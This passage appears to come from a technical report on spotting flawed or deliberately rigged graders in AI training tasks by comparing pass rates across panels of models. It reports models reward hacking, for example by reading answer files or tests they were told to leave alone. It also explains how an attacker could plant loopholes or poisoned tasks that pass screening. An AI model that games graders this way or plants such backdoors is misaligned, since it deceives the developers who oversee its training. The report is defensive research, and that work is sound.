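Unrelated model families help if the developer ranks each family separately. Combining them in one ranking can add false alarms, as the GSM8K results suggest. A better rule flags a task only if pass rates fall as models get stronger in each of two families. If testing either family alone wrongly flags 5% of sound tasks, and the errors have unrelated causes, requiring both wrongly flags only 0.25%. The rule should still catch a wrong answer key, because strong models from any developer tend to avoid the wrong answer, whereas one company's safety filters affect only its own models.

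A developer who tests many tasks should also correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks N tasks from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k / N, and flags the first k tasks. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of chance results among the flags at or below 5%. Four attempts per model can prove little under this procedure. The most extreme inversion is 0 of 4 for the stronger model and 4 of 4 for the weaker one. Two models that are equally good at a task produce that result up to once in 256 times, so among 1,000 tasks, at least 79 would have to show it before the procedure flagged any of them.

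None of these corrections explains why a weaker model outscored a stronger one, so someone has to read the transcripts. Buchanan and colleagues had AI agents examine transcripts together with task files and user reports, and run the reference solutions. The agents found 20 of the 28 tasks that the benchmark's maintainers eventually repaired, and flagged 15 others. These numbers probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the maintainers relied partly on its findings to decide which tasks to repair. In a separate trial on 34 tasks drawn from many benchmarks, reviewers confirmed 12 of its 14 flags.

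The strong model's failed attempts are the best place to start. A refusal, a cut-off answer or a real mistake suggests a false alarm, while correct work that the grader rejected suggests a fault in the grader. On five Terminal-Bench tasks, repairs, mostly to the grader, raised pass rates from 15% or less to over 50%.

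## Whether pass rates can expose a grader rigged on purpose

An attacker, unlike a careless author, can run well-known models on a task before delivering it and change the task until the models' pass rates look normal. The attacker could put a rigged grader in an environment that developers buy from an outside company or in a public training set that they download. An attacker could also be a customer of a company that sells training as a service and lets customers supply both the tasks and the grader.

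What a panel of reference models can reveal depends on what the attacker changed. The attacker may have given the grader a loophole that any model could find by accident, or made it reward a behaviour that reference models almost never show. The attacker may also have left the grader entirely correct and put the harm in the content of the tasks.

### The profile to expect from each kind of rigging

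The table starts from a sound task that five models solve 10% to 90% of the time and shows how each kind of rigging would change their pass rates. All the numbers are invented.

| Task | A (weakest) | B | C | D | E (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Loophole that passes 20% of failed attempts | 28% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| Grader passes correct work and a rare behaviour | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
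| Grader passes only the rare behaviour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned content, correct grader, no refusals | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Same, but C and E refuse 80% of the time | 10% | 25% | 10% | 75% | 18% |

A planted loophole follows the same acceptance formula as an accidental one, so it usually doesn't change the models' order. The loophole row also looks like a slightly easier sound task. If the models' abilities run from −1 to 3 as before, a sound task with discrimination 0.86 and difficulty 0.33 would give pass rates of 24%, 43%, 64%, 81% and 91%. Each is within about four points of the corresponding rate in the loophole row, and twenty attempts per model are far too few to detect differences that small.

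A reward for a rare behaviour changes pass rates even less. Suppose each model shows the behaviour in one attempt in 1,000. If the grader also passes correct work, the reward raises no model's pass rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. A panel that makes 100 attempts at the task has a 9.5% chance of producing the behaviour at least once, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

The attacker faces a similar limit, because training can reinforce only what the model does. Across 200 such tasks, the panel's 20,000 attempts would include the behaviour about 20 times, and training would start from similarly low numbers. But training makes a rewarded behaviour more common, while a profile counts each occurrence as just one more pass. If half of the attempts pass, those 20 would be among about 10,000 passes, and a reviewer who read 500 of them at random would have a 63% chance of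 finding at least one. Language models could read all 10,000, much as they read passing attempts for Luo and colleagues, but they would still have to recognise the behaviour as unwanted.

If the grader passes only the rare behaviour, the panel fails almost every time and the task looks very hard. An ordinary admission rule that requires at least one success in 128 attempts would reject the task 88% of the time.

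Poisoned content is the hardest kind to find from pass rates, because the grader makes no mistakes. Running wrong solutions through the grader wouldn't help, since it would correctly reject them. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that poisoned tasks making up about 2% of the training data gave models a hidden unsafe behaviour without changing the grader or harming ordinary performance. They chose the samples on which several models' attempts gave the most mixed results. Difficulty filters and retention rules that require reference models to disagree also favour tasks with mixed results, so they could let poisoned tasks through more easily than sound ones.

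### Comparing models that differ in safety training

The last row of the table suggests one way to find poisoned content. If a task rewards something that safety training discourages, some models will refuse it. If a model refuses with probability f and otherwise solves the task with probability s, its pass rate is s(1 − f). Two equally strong models can therefore have very different pass rates because their safety training differs. This is an inference from the formula, and no published study appears to have tested it on pass-rate profiles.

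Choosing the models would at least be easy. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One of the three traits they found was refusal strictness. A fixed test of 25 questions ranked new models on this trait in nearly the same order as the full set of benchmarks did (rank correlation 0.94). A developer could use such a test to find pairs of models that are similar in strength but differ widely in strictness.

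Refusals of harmless requests could cause false alarms. In the same study, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 for two of the benchmarks. A strict model would therefore also fail legitimate tasks in security or biology, as Claude Fable 5 did because of its filters. A gap between the two models would be more suspicious on a spreadsheet task, where neither has an obvious reason to refuse.

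Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the idea in *Bait*, a defence for companies that train models on their customers' environments. The company first trains a deliberately unsafe model. During the customer's training run, it mixes a few of that model's responses, typically 6 in a group of 24, with those of the model in training and sends them all to the customer's reward function. If the unsafe responses score at least as well on average as the others, the company reverses the rewards for that group.

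The defence missed about 5% of the groups that a harmful reward function had scored. A small model trained without the defence had a harmfulness score of 28.6. With the defence, the score was 6.8, the same as before training. On ordinary tasks, the false alarm rate reached 75% early in training, when the model was failing almost everything and the defence counted ties as warnings. The false alarms did little damage, because reversing equal rewards changes nothing. A panel that compared two models' pass rates would have to treat ties differently, or it would flag every task that both models failed.

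Huang and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew how it worked but not which responses were the probes. The share of missed groups rose to about 30%, though the trained model became no more harmful. With one probe per group instead of six, the informed attacker did better and the harmfulness score reached 13.7.

These results support the general idea of comparing a safe model with an unsafe one. But the unsafe model was built for the purpose, and the tasks asked openly for harmful answers. A grader that rewarded careless programming or excessive flattery might not separate strict models from lenient ones, because neither kind would refuse.

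### Planting known flaws to measure what profiles catch

No published study appears to have measured how often pass-rate profiles catch deliberately rigged graders. Hack-verifiable environments provide the tools for such a study. The designer plants a known flaw and a program records every time a model uses it, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the model cheated.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method with 21 text games. The model plays using a set of tools and can also browse a simulated file system. In single-player games, the planted flaw is either a file that contains the answer or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, the model can find a file that reveals its opponent's instructions or one that changes what the opponent sees.

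The table gives the share of three-game sequences in which each model used a flaw at least once. The last column gives the share of games it won when it didn't use one.

| Model | Answer file | Bug in the game | Average of all four flaws | Wins without a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
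| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11% | 44% | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 28.5% | 50.7% |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.33, which falls to 0.08 without Gemma 4. As with accidental loopholes, a model's strength poorly predicts how often it uses a planted flaw.

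Using a flaw also doesn't always help a model win. Reading the answer file reliably raised win rates, but some of the bugs made little difference, and a flaw that no model can use to win doesn't change a pass-rate profile. Models used flaws more often on harder games and less often when the flaw was harder to find. In one word-game experiment, two of the five models always read the answer file when the prompt told them where it was and never read it otherwise.

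In August, Roth and colleagues applied the method to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder the model could reach, with a note not to look there. Each model attempted each task once under each of several instructions, three of which appear below.

| Model | No warning | Warned that a flaw may exist | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
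| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent rise after the general warning could be due to chance, since the 12-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors. All the rates are lower bounds on cheating, because the monitor covers only the planted flaws.

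Researchers could test how well pass-rate profiles expose planted flaws by making two versions of each task, one clean and one flawed, and running the same panel of models on both. Someone who doesn't know which version is which would then apply the flagging rule to the pass rates. The share of flawed versions flagged is the catch rate, and the share of clean versions flagged is the false-alarm rate. For each flaw the rule missed, researchers could check the monitor's record to see whether the models never used the flaw or used it without noticeably changing the profile. More attempts would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

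Such a study would be affordable, at about $22,000. Testing 100 pairs of tasks with five models and twenty attempts per model on each version would take 20,000 runs, and the August experiment cost about $2,500 for 2,225 runs, or roughly $1.10 each. If profiles caught 30 of the 100 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 22% to 40%. The runs that Roth and colleagues published can't replace this study, because they include only five attempts per task under each instruction, one from each model, which give very little information about any single task.

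The 2026 paper *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* tested an auditor that examines formal checks of code. The test used 12 programming tasks, each with one clean version and one with a planted defect. The auditor found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean versions, but because there were only 12 pairs, the confidence interval for its catch rate is wide, running from 55% to 95%.

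The clean versions also have to be free of flaws, and tasks in popular benchmarks often aren't. Zeng and colleagues found an exploitable flaw in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, the version before the one used in August. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, the grader gave full marks to the reference solution with one block of its changes removed. If profiles flagged a supposedly clean task with such a flaw, the study would count a correct warning as a false alarm.

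Existing hack-verifiable environments would also have to change before they could stand in for rigged graders. The terminal tasks, which leak an answer but don't alter the grader, are closest to the loophole in the earlier table. Researchers would have to plant other flaws to represent a reward for rare behaviour or poisoned content. A harmless flaw, such as a reward for ending every file with a particular word, would be enough to test whether pass-rate profiles reveal it.

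### Precautions against an informed attacker

Keeping the panel secret takes little effort and makes it harder for a supplier to adjust tasks to the exact models that will test them, but it probably helps less than it seems to. A developer who picks five models at random from 15 suitable ones has 3,003 possible panels, but many models fail and succeed on the same tasks, so a profile that looks normal on one panel will often look normal on another. Guo and colleagues chose their samples using Llama models, and the effect carried over to Qwen and Mistral models. Unreleased models would make a better secret panel, since an attacker can't run them. The developer should also avoid telling suppliers exactly why a task failed, because a supplier who can resubmit tasks could use the explanations to work out the test.

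Profiling each supplier's tasks as a group helps detect faults that the tasks share. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found 219 flaws in an audit of AI agent benchmarks, most of which affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Suppose a shared loophole raises a model's average pass rate from 50% to 52.5%. Nobody could detect that increase on one task, but over 500 tasks with twenty attempts each, it is five times the standard error. The developer would still need to know the tasks' expected difficulty to within about two percentage points, and available estimates are rarely that accurate.

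Average pass rates are a poor way to find a few rigged tasks among many sound ones. Suppose 10 of a supplier's 500 tasks contain poisoned content, and two equally strong models each solve every task 70% of the time, except that the stricter one refuses half of its attempts at the poisoned tasks. Its pass rate on those falls to 35%, but the average gap over all 500 tasks is only 0.7 points, about one standard error. Comparing the models on each task works better. Flagging every task on which the stricter model trails by at least 30 points would catch about seven of the 10 poisoned tasks, along with 14 sound ones, and a reviewer could easily read all 21. Real pairs of models are never equally good at everything, so the true number of false alarms would be higher. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that, outside reinforcement learning, poisoned fine-tuning data can also survive screening of the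 whole dataset.

Inspecting the grader directly is a stronger precaution against a planted loophole. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing graders (feeding them many automatically generated answers) before training and comparing a permissive version of each grader with a strict one. Random answers would seldom include a behaviour that the attacker chose for its rarity, so someone should also read the grader's code. The reviewer has to read the tasks as well to find poisoned content.

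The developer can also keep checking after training starts, when a rewarded behaviour becomes more common and therefore easier to find. *Avalon-M1* audited its training records every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 attempts across 147 environments each time. It looked for large clusters of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning reward. It also reconstructed the work behind the three best attempts in each environment to see what it did.
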